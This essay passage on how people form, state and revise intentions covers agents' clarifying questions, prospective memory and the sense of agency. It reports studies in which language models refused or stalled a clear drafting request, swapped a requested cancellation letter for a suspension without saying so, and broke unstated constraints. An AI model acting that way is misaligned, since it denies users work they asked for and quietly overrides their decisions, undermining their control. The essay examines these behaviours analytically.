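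Language models share some of this background. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements. Models were on average 22.6 per cent less accurate on a requirement when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1 per cent of cases, they met the unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time.

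Models met 70.7 per cent of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent of those that applied in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. People who write prompts don't always know which requirements they need to state. When Yang and colleagues took requirements from existing prompts, the models met 65.2 per cent of them even when they were left unstated.

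As the prompts grew to include up to 19 requirements, accuracy on the stated ones also fell by as much as 19 per cent, with the largest drops in smaller models. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones probably guess unstated requirements better and handle longer lists, since the stronger models in the study already guessed more than the weaker ones did. But a model can only guess what is common enough to have appeared in its training, or what it can find out about the user. General knowledge would not be enough for it to guess that a particular traveller has a bad knee.

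A short request can also stop working when the model is updated, because it relies on the model's default behaviour for whatever the user left unstated. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements lost more than 20 per cent in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

### What the traveller should have typed

The traveller's seven words leave out limits, exact terms and preferences, the three omissions that Wen and colleagues found. Some of these omissions may do no harm, since the agent may be able to find the city and the nights in her calendar.

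The word "book" is riskier. Suppose her agent has a setting that makes it ask before spending money. The agent responds to her sentence with a list of hotels if the setting is on, but books one if it is off. If she thinks it is on when it is off, she makes a mode error much like the one the investigators suspected at Strasbourg. The agent's skill with language may not prevent the mistake, because "book" is a normal way to ask for a purchase.

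The confirmation email may also leave her in the gulf of evaluation. It lists the hotel's name, the dates and the price, but not that the agent took "near" to mean within three kilometres, or that it passed over a closer hotel to save eight euros. She could find this out with a map and another search, but that is much of the work she wanted to avoid. Adding "2.8 km from the venue, about 35 minutes on foot" to the email would help her in roughly the way the extra zeros helped pilots.

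She could have written, "Book a hotel for the Lisbon conference, 11 to 14 May, no more than 15 minutes' walk from the venue, with free cancellation." That states what she has decided and what the agent would be unlikely to guess. It doesn't define "cheap", because she has never settled on a figure. If she made one up to be precise, say 140 euros a night, it could rule out a room next door to the venue for 145. She would do better to add "show me three options at different prices before you pay", and decide when she sees them.

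## How systems infer what a person wants, and when they should ask

The traveller's agent has to work out what she probably wants from her seven words, her calendar and perhaps a record of earlier trips, and then decide whether to book a room or ask her something first. Designers of software assistants faced both problems long before language models, and the mathematics they used still applies.

### Working back from behaviour to goals

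The standard method is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the system factors in what the person has just done. P(evidence | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that she would behave as she did if she had that goal. The system multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

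Suppose that 2 per cent of conference travellers have trouble walking and need a hotel within 200 metres of the venue, while the rest can manage a kilometre. Suppose also that 90 per cent of those who have trouble walking would ask for a hotel "near" the venue, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The probability that a traveller who writes "near" has trouble walking is then (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3), or about 6 per cent. That is nearly three times the prior of 2 per cent, but a system that had to guess would still assume that the traveller could walk a kilometre.

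If she has a bad knee, the guess is wrong even though every number in the calculation is accurate, because the prior describes travellers in general and she isn't typical. She has to say more, or correct the agent more often, to get what a typical traveller gets with one word. Records of her own trips would help, because the agent could then use a prior based on where she has stayed before. But if the designers left her need off the list of goals, its prior is zero and no evidence can raise it.

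*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early system of this kind called LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut estimated the probability that a user reading a message would want to open her calendar or schedule a meeting. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then kept learning from its user by storing a message as another example if she opened her calendar soon after reading it. LookOut estimated the final probability directly from the text, but the share of scheduling messages in its training data acted as a prior. Someone who received one scheduling message in fifty might therefore have had too many offers of help at first, unless the developers had corrected for the even split.

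With a language model, the prior is harder to inspect. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out that designers may have no trustworthy prior over what users want. The probabilities a model assigns to sentences are a poor substitute, because they shift with typos and length. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model write out a few possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation. If none of these intents involves a bad knee, the system in effect treats a bad knee as impossible until the user writes something that brings it up.

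Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Giving REVOIR examples of some users' preferences raised the share of preferences it satisfied for other users from 49.5 to 56 per cent. So knowing what other people like helps, but these other users came from the same test set as the examples and probably weren't very unusual.

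### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Even an accurate probability doesn't settle what to do, because that also depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Horvitz's rule compares the expected utility of each option. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, then:

Expected utility of acting = p × (value of acting if she has the goal) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if she doesn't)

The system makes the same calculation for asking and for doing nothing, and picks the option with the highest result. Usually an unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted action, and a question before a wanted action is a small nuisance. In such cases, the system should do nothing when p is low, ask when it is moderate, and act when it is high.

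The two thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted action is more disruptive, so the system should be surer before it acts. If she is in a hurry, doing nothing when she wanted help is worse than it would otherwise be. LookOut's users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. The program could also do less when it was unsure. For example, if it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

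To apply the rule to the hotel, suppose that a booking is worth 10 to the traveller if the agent has guessed correctly and −20 if it hasn't, and that asking is worth 6 either way. These values are only illustrative. The agent should book without asking if

10p − 20(1 − p) > 6

which simplifies to 30p > 26, so p must be above about 0.87. Doing nothing is worth 0 and never wins, since she has asked for a hotel.

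That threshold is hard to meet because p is the probability that the whole booking is right. If the agent is 95 per cent sure of each of the dates, the distance, the price and the cancellation terms, and these are independent, it is only about 81 per cent sure of all four, so it should ask.

Now suppose she can cancel free of charge, so a wrong booking causes only the bother of cancelling, valued at, say, −2. The condition becomes 10p − 2(1 − p) > 6, and the threshold falls to about 0.67, so the agent can now book when it is only 81 per cent sure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated users who asked ambiguous questions. When these users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the comparison methods needed more.

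Free cancellation helps only if she notices the mistake in time. If she would miss half of the wrong bookings, the average loss from a wrong booking is 11 and the threshold rises again to about 0.81. A confirmation email that states the walking distance helps her notice a mistake, which makes it more reasonable for the agent to act without asking.

### What makes a question worth asking

The value of 6 for asking rests on an unstated assumption, possibly that her answer lets the agent book the right room, worth 10, and that interrupting her subtracts 4. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the general calculation. The value of a question is the expected utility of acting after the answer minus the expected utility of acting now, and the agent should ask only if this exceeds the utility lost by asking.

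If p is 0.7, booking now is worth 1 to the traveller. If the agent asks first and her answer settles the matter, the booking is worth 10, less 4 for the time the question takes, which leaves 6. If she can't answer, the agent learns nothing and the lost time leaves her with −3.

A question can also reduce uncertainty without being useful. Asking which floor she wants to sleep on would tell the agent something new, but the answer wouldn't improve the booking because she doesn't care. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version of their system that chose questions by how much information they would yield. It answered about as accurately as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences when it had examples. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions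 as REVOIR.

Whether an agent should ask a question also depends on what else needs the person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that rely on one person's help. An agent that searches for a missing detail itself leaves that person free to help with another task. If the agent has other work to do while it waits for a reply, asking straight away becomes more attractive.

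### When the person has no answer yet

If the agent asks the traveller for a price limit, she has none. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models for situations like this, in which people work out what they want by seeing possibilities.

The researchers began with a simulated user. A language model took a finished piece of work, such as a story, and listed the requirements it met. It then rewrote these in more and more general terms and arranged them in trees, so that "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then "includes a cat". At the start, the simulated user was aware of only a few general requirements, so it could ask for a poem with an animal in it, but not for one with a cat.

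The user discovers a more specific requirement when the assistant asks about it directly or writes something that satisfies it. Related alternatives also help. For example, a poem about a dog may bring the user closer to realising that it wants one about a cat.

Each reply's training score is the number of requirements it led the user to discover, minus a penalty of up to 1 for length. In most of the training, this penalty was 0.001 for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond 250, so a 750-token reply that led to two discoveries would score 1.5. Kim and colleagues used these scores to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to produce higher-scoring replies.

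In simulated creative writing, the best version of Qwen scored 45.2 out of 100 for discovery, compared with 39.0 for the original model when a prompt told it to help users explore. Llama did not improve on technical writing. With only the prompt, Llama did worse on all three types of task because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Kim and colleagues designed the users that way, so the simulator partly guarantees this result.

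The study with people is a better test. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 75 crowdworkers to the original Qwen, the prompted version or a DiscoverLLM version, and asked them to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with it over at least eight turns.

Among DiscoverLLM's users, 84 per cent rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the original model and 72 per cent for the prompted one. If participants were split evenly, 25 to a group, the gap between DiscoverLLM and the original model was one person. DiscoverLLM's users also spent less time and were more satisfied early on, but the study is weak evidence of a large benefit.

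Some participants wrote that the model "anticipated what I was thinking". It may have helped them discover a preference they were already inclined towards. Or they may have adopted an idea from the model and then felt it had been theirs, much as people in the choice-blindness experiment explained choices they hadn't made. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some users may construct their intents entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over them. Their simulator leaves this out, because its users can discover only requirements that were in the tree from the start.

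It also assumes that users never change their minds. This was mostly true, since only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal, such as a request for free verse followed by a request for rhyme. But the conversations were short writing tasks with little at stake.

### What different systems assume

Asking a user for a price limit assumes that she has one, while showing her three hotels may not assume this. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and classified the assumptions behind such designs. They use "intent" to mean the condition an outcome has to meet, whether the user has committed to it or merely wants it, so their term is broader than "intention".

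Their taxonomy has six facets, including how directly the user expresses an intent, who shapes it and how long the system retains it. The facet they call "gap" matters most here. It describes what a system assumes about the details a user left out, and the traveller's request contains all three kinds of gap:

- She doesn't care about the floor, so any reasonable choice will do. The agent can pick one and let her change it.
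- She has decided how far she will walk but hasn't said so. The agent can ask her, or propose a distance for her to confirm or correct.
- She hasn't settled on a price. The agent can show her different hotels and let her form a view.

Some designs treat the request as complete. Given the traveller's sentence, an agent built this way will fill in the walking distance as freely as the floor.

Similar ways of finding out what a person wants can rest on different assumptions. Suppose someone booking a hotel knows she is willing to walk up to 15 minutes but hasn't decided how much to spend. She can answer "How far will you walk?" but not "How much will you pay?" Showing her three hotels can help her form a preference about price. But it may just make her search for a walking distance she could have stated, and all three hotels may be too far away.

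Ram and colleagues found that systems often show users something to react to, even when the users already know what they want. Most systems stick to one mechanism instead of switching as the user's ideas become clearer. The review covers creative and open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, so these patterns may not hold for booking agents. Still, one mechanism won't suit every detail of the traveller's request.

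### Do current models ask when they should?

AI agents mostly ask too little. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and removed information about the goal, the context or the constraints, or made it vague. They ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and tools). On the incomplete tasks, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs on average in three harnesses and in 26.6 per cent in the fourth. The models were the same, so the harness has a large effect on whether an agent asks.

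When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents completed 77.5 per cent of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every completed run broke at least one constraint. It would be harsh to blame the agents for breaking rules they weren't told about. When the instructions mentioned restrictions but left their scope unclear, agents had a reason to ask, yet they still broke the rules in 53 per cent of runs.

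Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking without answering the agents' questions. They replaced the results of each run that contained a question with the results from runs with full instructions. For tasks with a missing goal, this raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent, less than half of the 76.5 per cent that agents achieved with full instructions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) offers the explanation that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when they need clarification. More reasoning doesn't seem to correct this. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, the model asked very few questions. They suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to check whether it had understood the request.

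Telling models to ask does not ensure that they ask useful questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested whether eight models asked about users' standing rules, which would be useful in later sessions. Six of them asked no more than about one such question every seven sessions. Even when forced to ask a question in every session, the models covered less than 16 per cent of the rules.

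Training agents to judge when to ask works better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of cases across both vague and clear instructions. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software tasks, warns that too many questions waste users' effort and can fill the model's context with irrelevant answers.

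### Predicting a choice before the person has made it

Suppose the traveller is invited to next year's conference. She has attended five years running, and her agent estimates a probability of 0.95 that she will want to go again. With the values from the hotel example, booking a flight is worth 8.5 and asking her is worth 6, so the agent should buy the ticket.

But she hasn't decided to go, so she has no intention for the agent to carry out, even if its prediction is excellent. The agent estimated what she would choose if she considered the invitation, then acted as though she had already chosen. Whether the law would treat the ticket as her purchase is a separate question.

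Horvitz's rule can handle this case, but the agent applied it to the wrong goal. It should have estimated the probability that she has decided to go, and counted a ticket bought before she decided as a mistake. If that probability is 0.4, booking is worth −8 and the agent should ask. But a system that is good at predicting preferences may not estimate commitment at all. Ram and colleagues found that almost none of the systems they reviewed distinguished a tentative preference from a firm commitment. They suggest that a system might show a preview when an intent is likely but tentative, and act when it is firm.

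A system can use Bayes' rule to infer commitment. If the traveller has asked for leave that week, turned down another invitation and stopped comparing conferences, she has probably decided, because people do these things more often after a decision than before one. In Bratman's theory, intentions rule out conflicting options and lead to further planning, so a system can look for signs of both.

The objection also has less force when the person has chosen a goal but left open how to reach it. The traveller in the original example intends to have a room in Lisbon but never formed an intention about the street. When her agent predicts that she would prefer a quiet street, it fills in a plan that she deliberately left partial, which serves her intention to have a room.

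Her later approval of the flight wouldn't show that the agent had read her intention correctly. She might go because she already had the ticket, and come to think of the trip as her own idea. Ram and colleagues warn of "induced" intents, in which people mistake a system's suggestion for their own intention. If the agent also learns from her past trips, as LookOut learned from its user's behaviour, it will count this one as further evidence that she wants to attend, which will increase its confidence next year.

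## How intentions are kept, lost and revised

Suppose the traveller has now decided to attend next year's conference. Registration opens in three weeks, so she has to keep her intention until then and act on it at the right time. People often fail to do this, and they sometimes have good reason to change their minds in the meantime.

### From intending to doing

Psychologists usually study intentions by asking people what they intend to do and later checking what they did. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour across 422 studies, which Sheeran had pooled in 2002. Intentions therefore accounted for about 28 per cent (0.53 squared) of the variance in behaviour between people. Intentions predicted behaviour better than attitudes or personality did.

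A correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show that the intentions caused the behaviour. Someone who already runs three times a week will intend to run next week and will probably do so, but habit might explain both. Experiments avoid this problem by changing some people's intentions and comparing their behaviour with that of others. When Webb and Sheeran pooled such experiments in 2006, they found that a medium-to-large change in intentions changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations.

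The correlation and the experimental effect are closer than they look, because the size of the effect depends on how far the experiments shifted people's intentions. Suppose they shifted intentions by 0.65 standard deviations, about midway between what psychologists call a medium (0.5) and a large (0.8) effect. If the correlation were entirely causal, behaviour should have shifted by 0.53 × 0.65, or about 0.34 standard deviations, which is close to the observed shift. The match could be partly coincidence, since an experiment may also change behaviour without changing intentions. But the experimental figure alone is not evidence that the correlation exaggerates the influence of intentions.

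Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who don't do what they intended, rather than from people who act without intending to. Sheeran and Webb call the first group "inclined abstainers". Some forget. In one experiment they cite, 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot an intended action after five seconds, and 24 per cent did so when their attention was divided. Others miss a brief opportunity, have second thoughts at the last moment or avoid checking their progress.

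The best sign that someone will act on an intention is that it stays the same when researchers ask about it again. Experience with a behaviour at first makes intentions more stable, and so better predictors of it. After enough repetition, though, familiar surroundings trigger the behaviour by habit, and intentions predict it less well.

### Letting a cue start the action

Habits take time to form, but a person can link an action to a cue with a single decision. Implementation intentions, the when-where-and-how plans that Keller and colleagues found helpful, work this way. They often take an if-then form, such as "If I sit down at my desk on the morning of the 22nd, then I'll register for the conference."

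If the traveller had only resolved to register soon, she would have to notice a suitable moment and decide to use it. With the if-then plan, she has already made that decision. Sitting down at her desk should remind her of the plan, and she can start without considering whether it is a good time. The cue now controls when she starts, although she chose it herself.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests found that such plans helped people manage their thoughts, feelings and behaviour, with effects ranging from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations depending on the outcome. This means the average person with a plan does better than about 61 to 75 per cent of people without one. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 estimate of 0.65 is near the top of the newer range, so it is probably too optimistic for many purposes.

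Plans worked better when they had an if-then format, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. Studies that differ in these ways may differ in others too, but the finding about motivation makes sense, because a cue can help a person start something she wants to do but doesn't give her a reason to want it. The cue also has to occur, and it won't if the traveller is ill on the 22nd and doesn't sit down at her desk.

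### Remembering with and without help

Prospective memory is memory for things one means to do later. According to *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), diary studies suggest that 50 to 70 per cent of everyday memory failures are failures of prospective memory. People guard against these failures by storing intentions outside their heads, for instance by making a calendar entry, setting an alarm or leaving a letter next to the front door. Researchers call this intention offloading.

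Laboratory studies of prospective memory mostly ruled out such aids until Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, devised a task that allows them. Ten numbered circles appear in a box on a screen, and participants drag them to the bottom edge in order. At the start of each trial, they learn that one or three of the circles must go to a different edge. For example, they might have to drag number 3 to the top, but nothing about its appearance marks it as special when they reach it.

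Participants can keep the instruction in mind while they move circles 1 and 2, or they can begin by dragging number 3 close to the top edge, where its position will remind them what to do with it. Gilbert told them about this trick but let them choose whether to use it. They used it more when they had three special circles to remember than when they had one.

Reminders greatly reduce forgetting. In a harder version of the task, people forgot roughly 45 per cent of the special circles when they relied on memory and roughly 5 per cent when they used reminders.

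The task lasts only seconds, so Gilbert also tested whether performance on it was related to remembering intentions over several days. He invited participants to visit a web page on three days over the following week, for a small bonus each time. People who had done better with the circles remembered more of the visits. The relationship was weak, but it was stronger than for the more traditional memory tests he tried.

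### Too many reminders or too few

Setting a reminder takes some effort, and nobody needs one to eat lunch. To find out whether people use reminders sensibly, Gilbert and his colleagues gave them a price. In this version, participants earn 10 points for each special circle they get right from memory, and a smaller number, which varies from trial to trial, for each one they get right with reminders. On some trials they have to use one method or the other, so the researchers can measure how accurate each person is with both. The two methods are equally good when reminders pay

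10 × (accuracy from memory) / (accuracy with reminders)

points per circle. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, used this method in two experiments. In the first, the untrained group got 65 per cent of the circles right from memory and 97 per cent with reminders. They should have chosen reminders only when these paid at least 6.7 points or so, but on average they switched to them at about 5.1. They were giving up points to avoid relying on memory.

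One reason was that they underestimated themselves. Before the main task, they expected to get 47 per cent right from memory. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, found that less confident people set more reminders, whatever their actual ability. They analysed data from 363 people, and the pattern held both for the half or so who had to discover the trick with the circles for themselves and for the rest.

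Low confidence doesn't fully explain why people use too many reminders. In an earlier experiment, easy practice and praise made one group overconfident, and they still used too many. People may also want to avoid the effort of remembering, since they chose better when they earned money for good performance. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022) found in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* that people's choices were also closer to the best ones when reminders were described as losing points instead of earning fewer.

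In one study that Gilbert and colleagues review, adults aged 65 to 84 were overconfident about their memory and set too few reminders to make up for their forgetting.

Ngai and Gilbert tried to correct both errors with five practice trials. Before each trial, people predicted how many circles they would remember, and afterwards they saw how many they had remembered. In the first experiment, with 164 people, the trained group switched to reminders 0.8 points too early on average, compared with 1.6 points for the untrained group.

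The second experiment, with 416 people, did not replicate this. The group with the full training switched 1.1 points too early and the untrained group 0.8. But these averages could miss an improvement, because people who use too many reminders cancel out those who use too few. Ngai and Gilbert also measured how far each person was from their own best switching point, in either direction. On this measure, training reduced the average error from 2.4 to 2.0 points. The improvement was small, and they had not registered this analysis in advance, so the training is promising but unproven.

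The experiment doesn't show whether people set too many reminders in daily life, because the researchers imposed the penalty for using them. An alarm on a phone takes a few seconds to set, and a missed flight may cost hundreds of euros, so someone who sets a few unnecessary alarms may be behaving sensibly.

### What stays in memory

When people store an intention outside their heads, what they remember about it seems to change. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment by Landsiedel and Gilbert, who scanned people's brains during the circle task. One area at the front of the brain contains information about exactly what a person intends to do, and its activity normally falls while the person holds an intention in mind. It fell less once people had set reminders. A nearby area, which may track that something remains to be done, was as active with reminders as without.

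So people may stop keeping the details in mind while still being aware that they have something to do. This evidence is indirect because it depends on inferring what people were thinking from which brain areas were active, and Gilbert himself has called that kind of inference relatively weak.

Offloading one intention can also free up memory for others. In another experiment, people mostly set reminders for the intentions that earned them the most, and then remembered more of the less valuable ones. But someone whose phone dies may remember to buy stamps and forget that she has a train to catch.

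### Picking up after an interruption

People can also lose track of an intention after they have started to carry it out. In a model that Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed in 2002, each goal has a level of activation, which rises when a person thinks about the goal and fades when she doesn't. The most active goal directs what she does. If the phone rings while she is filling in a form, answering it becomes her most active goal, and the goal of finishing the form starts to fade. To resume, she needs a cue that reactivates the old goal, such as the half-filled form itself. The cue works best if she connected it with the goal before she turned away.

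Gilbert's first experiments with the circles fit this account. Half of the participants had to answer an arithmetic question partway through each trial. When the circles were fixed in place and nobody could set reminders, interrupted participants got fewer of the special circles right. When the circles could be moved, interrupted participants set more reminders and did about as well as uninterrupted participants. But in the version without reminders, the arithmetic question also lengthened the delay from about 7 to 12 seconds, and the extra time might have caused some of the forgetting.

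AI agents create interruptions of this kind when they work for twenty minutes and then come back with a question. If the agent asked only "Is 145 euros all right?", the traveller would have to recall what she had asked for. She could answer more easily if the agent repeated her request, along with the dates and the walking distance.

### Changing one's mind after telling the machine

So far, the person has wanted to do what she first intended, but she may also change her mind after telling a machine what to do. If the assistant understands ordinary language, a new instruction should be enough. But assistants increasingly draw on earlier conversations, and *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) investigated whether this history can interfere with new instructions.

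Yang first tested six language models. Each had a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex four months earlier. In two-thirds of the runs, the executive defended this decision, sometimes with doubts, and then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In the rest, the executive came to regret the decision, then asked for an announcement that ruled out Alex's return. The executive never explained the change of mind.

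GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 of its runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. Kimi mostly refused outright, while Claude mostly asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When Yang gave the same requests to five of the models without any earlier conversation, they wrote the message all 130 times, so the earlier conversation must have caused the resistance, at least in those models.

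Some resistance seems reasonable. A human assistant who had heard the executive defend the decision ten times might ask what had changed. But the instruction was clear, and the executive had asked only for a draft, which could still be thrown away. A model could have written the email and raised its concern below it.

Models also made changes that the executive hadn't asked for in 36 per cent of the 197 messages they produced, most often by adding an apology or making the tone more conciliatory. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45 cases the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead.

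Yang ran an experiment with 360 adults in the United States to find out how such behaviour affects people. Participants imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a startup, chose their three best reasons for supporting it, and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. In the scenario, the main investor later pulled out $6,000. All the participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment.

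Yang had written all of the assistant's replies in advance and randomly assigned participants to one of six versions. One version simply supplied the cancellation letter. Three challenged the decision before writing anything, and one asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view first. The last supplied a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without pointing out the difference. Participants could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back, but couldn't edit it themselves.

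When the assistant complied, 88 per cent of participants sent the cancellation letter. When it substituted a suspension letter, 87 per cent still sent a letter, but only 12 per cent sent a cancellation, while 75 per cent sent the suspension. Those 75 per cent could have read the letter in full, and the assistant would have corrected it if they had asked for it to say they were leaving.

Participants had little reason to suspect the switch. They rated the assistant that switched the letter as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that complied. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 later said they still wanted to cancel and 34 said they wanted to suspend. The letter may have persuaded those 34, or they may have overlooked the change and then adopted suspension as their own view, as people did in the choice-blindness experiment. Yang asked about their final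 intention only after they had sent the letter, so the data can't distinguish these explanations.

Many participants were probably never very committed to cancelling. Even when the assistant complied, 43 per cent said afterwards that they would rather suspend the investment. The money was imaginary, and someone withdrawing her own $10,000 would probably read the letter more carefully. Still, because Yang assigned the versions at random, the switched letter must explain most of the drop from 88 to 12 per cent.

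Open challenges had a different effect. Between 47 and 60 per cent of people whose assistant challenged them sent a letter, as did 61 per cent of those whose assistant offered its view. All of these letters were cancellations. Even a polite offer of advice made people less likely to carry out their decision, though some may have had good reasons to reconsider. People who were challenged at least knew there was something to think about.

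A new instruction shouldn't always override an earlier one. Yang also collected public reports from users. In one, a programmer who wanted to learn how a project worked told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused. Unlike the executive and the investors, the programmer had set a rule for exactly this situation, and was delighted that the assistant followed it.

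### Reminders and agents

If a person changes her mind after instructing an agent, the agent can still carry out the instructions without her. A change of mind matters less if she has only set a reminder, because she still has to act when it goes off.

In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) asked 152 university students to send an email at 7 p.m. two days later. One group set a reminder, a second scheduled the email to go out automatically, and a third relied on memory. The email arrived within 15 minutes of 7 p.m. for 84 per cent of the reminder group, 92 per cent of the scheduling group and 37 per cent of the memory group. The difference between the reminder and scheduling groups could easily be due to chance. Four of the scheduled emails did not arrive on time, possibly because of scheduling errors.

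On this evidence, automatic action is at least as reliable as a reminder. But the students had no particular reason to change their minds in those two days, and Silva and colleagues counted every punctual email as a success, which would have included any that a student no longer wanted to send.

Suppose the traveller can either set an alarm for the day registration opens or tell her agent to register her then. A week beforehand, her sister announces a wedding on the same dates. If she has set an alarm, she doesn't need to do anything, because when it rings she will think of the wedding and ignore it. If she has instructed the agent, she must remember to cancel the instruction without a reminder. If she forgets, the agent will pay the fee.

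She may also be less likely to think of it in time. The students who relied on memory recalled thinking about the email 5.8 times on average over the two days, compared with 3.5 for those with a reminder and 2.6 for those who had scheduled it. These are rough estimates from memory, but someone who rarely thinks about a task has fewer chances to notice that it no longer fits her plans.

Alarms, however, give people a chance to put things off. If the traveller is tired when the alarm rings, she may decide to register the next day, when the places may have gone. Bratman's theatre-goer was right not to reconsider her decision at the door, and an agent would never reconsider it for her. Automatic action therefore suits intentions that people seldom have good reason to abandon but often fail to carry out, such as paying the rent.

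For a non-refundable conference fee, the traveller might do better with something in between. The agent could fill in the registration form and ask her on the day whether to pay. The question would remind her to act and give her a chance to say that she is going to a wedding instead.

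## How the feeling of being in control arises

Suppose the traveller's agent has filled in the conference form and asks whether to pay, and she presses one key to let it finish. Whether she feels that she registered herself depends on how people come to have a sense of agency. Psychologists have two main explanations, both developed for simple movements such as moving a cursor. One starts from the signals that move the body, and the other from what the person was thinking just before the event.

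### The comparator model

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) explains how the model accounts for the sense of agency. Suppose someone uses a mouse to move a cursor 10 centimetres to the right, onto a button.

1. Her motor system turns this goal into a motor command, a signal to the muscles.
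2. Her brain keeps a copy of the command, called an efference copy.
3. It uses the copy to predict the feedback, such as how her arm will feel and where the cursor will go.
4. Her muscles carry out the command, and her eyes, skin and joints send back the actual feedback.
5. Her brain compares the two by subtracting the actual feedback from the prediction.

If the cursor moves 10 centimetres as predicted, the difference is zero and she feels that she moved it. If it moves only 4 centimetres, or drifts upwards, there is a prediction error and she feels less strongly that she moved it. No real movement matches its prediction exactly, so the model has to allow for small errors.

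The brain also needs these predictions to control fast movements, because feedback arrives too slowly to guide them. By comparing a prediction with the goal, the brain can correct a command before the movement goes wrong.

The model explains why people can't tickle themselves. Because they predict the touch of their own fingers, it feels weaker than the same touch from someone else. The model also fits the joystick study by Farrer and colleagues, in which people attributed their own movements to someone else when the cursor went far enough off course.

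### Two difficulties for the model

When a movement goes as predicted, the comparison between predicted and actual feedback produces no error signal, and it is hard to see how the absence of a signal could make someone feel that she did something. The model also implies that the brain weakens or cancels the feedback it predicted. Yet people clearly experience the results of their actions, as a cook does when she tastes her own soufflé, and they often act in order to experience them.

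One reply is that there is little feeling to explain. Moore notes that people are usually only dimly aware of their sense of agency. They may notice it mainly when something goes wrong, and the model explains those cases best.

Another possible reply is that a zero error counts only when the brain has also sent a command. Someone who correctly predicts that a lift will rise after another passenger presses the button also has zero error, but she doesn't feel that she moved the lift. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* (van der Weiden, Porcu and Liepelt, 2022) cites a study in which people could fully predict a touch on the finger and the sound that followed it, but an indirect measure found no feeling of agency when they had not acted. If the brain registers both the command and the match, it has a positive signal after all, though this still doesn't explain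 why the combination feels like anything.

The other difficulty is that people sometimes work out afterwards what they have done. Someone who hears a glass break behind her may conclude that her elbow knocked it off the table. She hadn't predicted the crash, so she had no prediction to compare it with. She infers that her elbow was the cause, much as she might infer that a gust of wind was.

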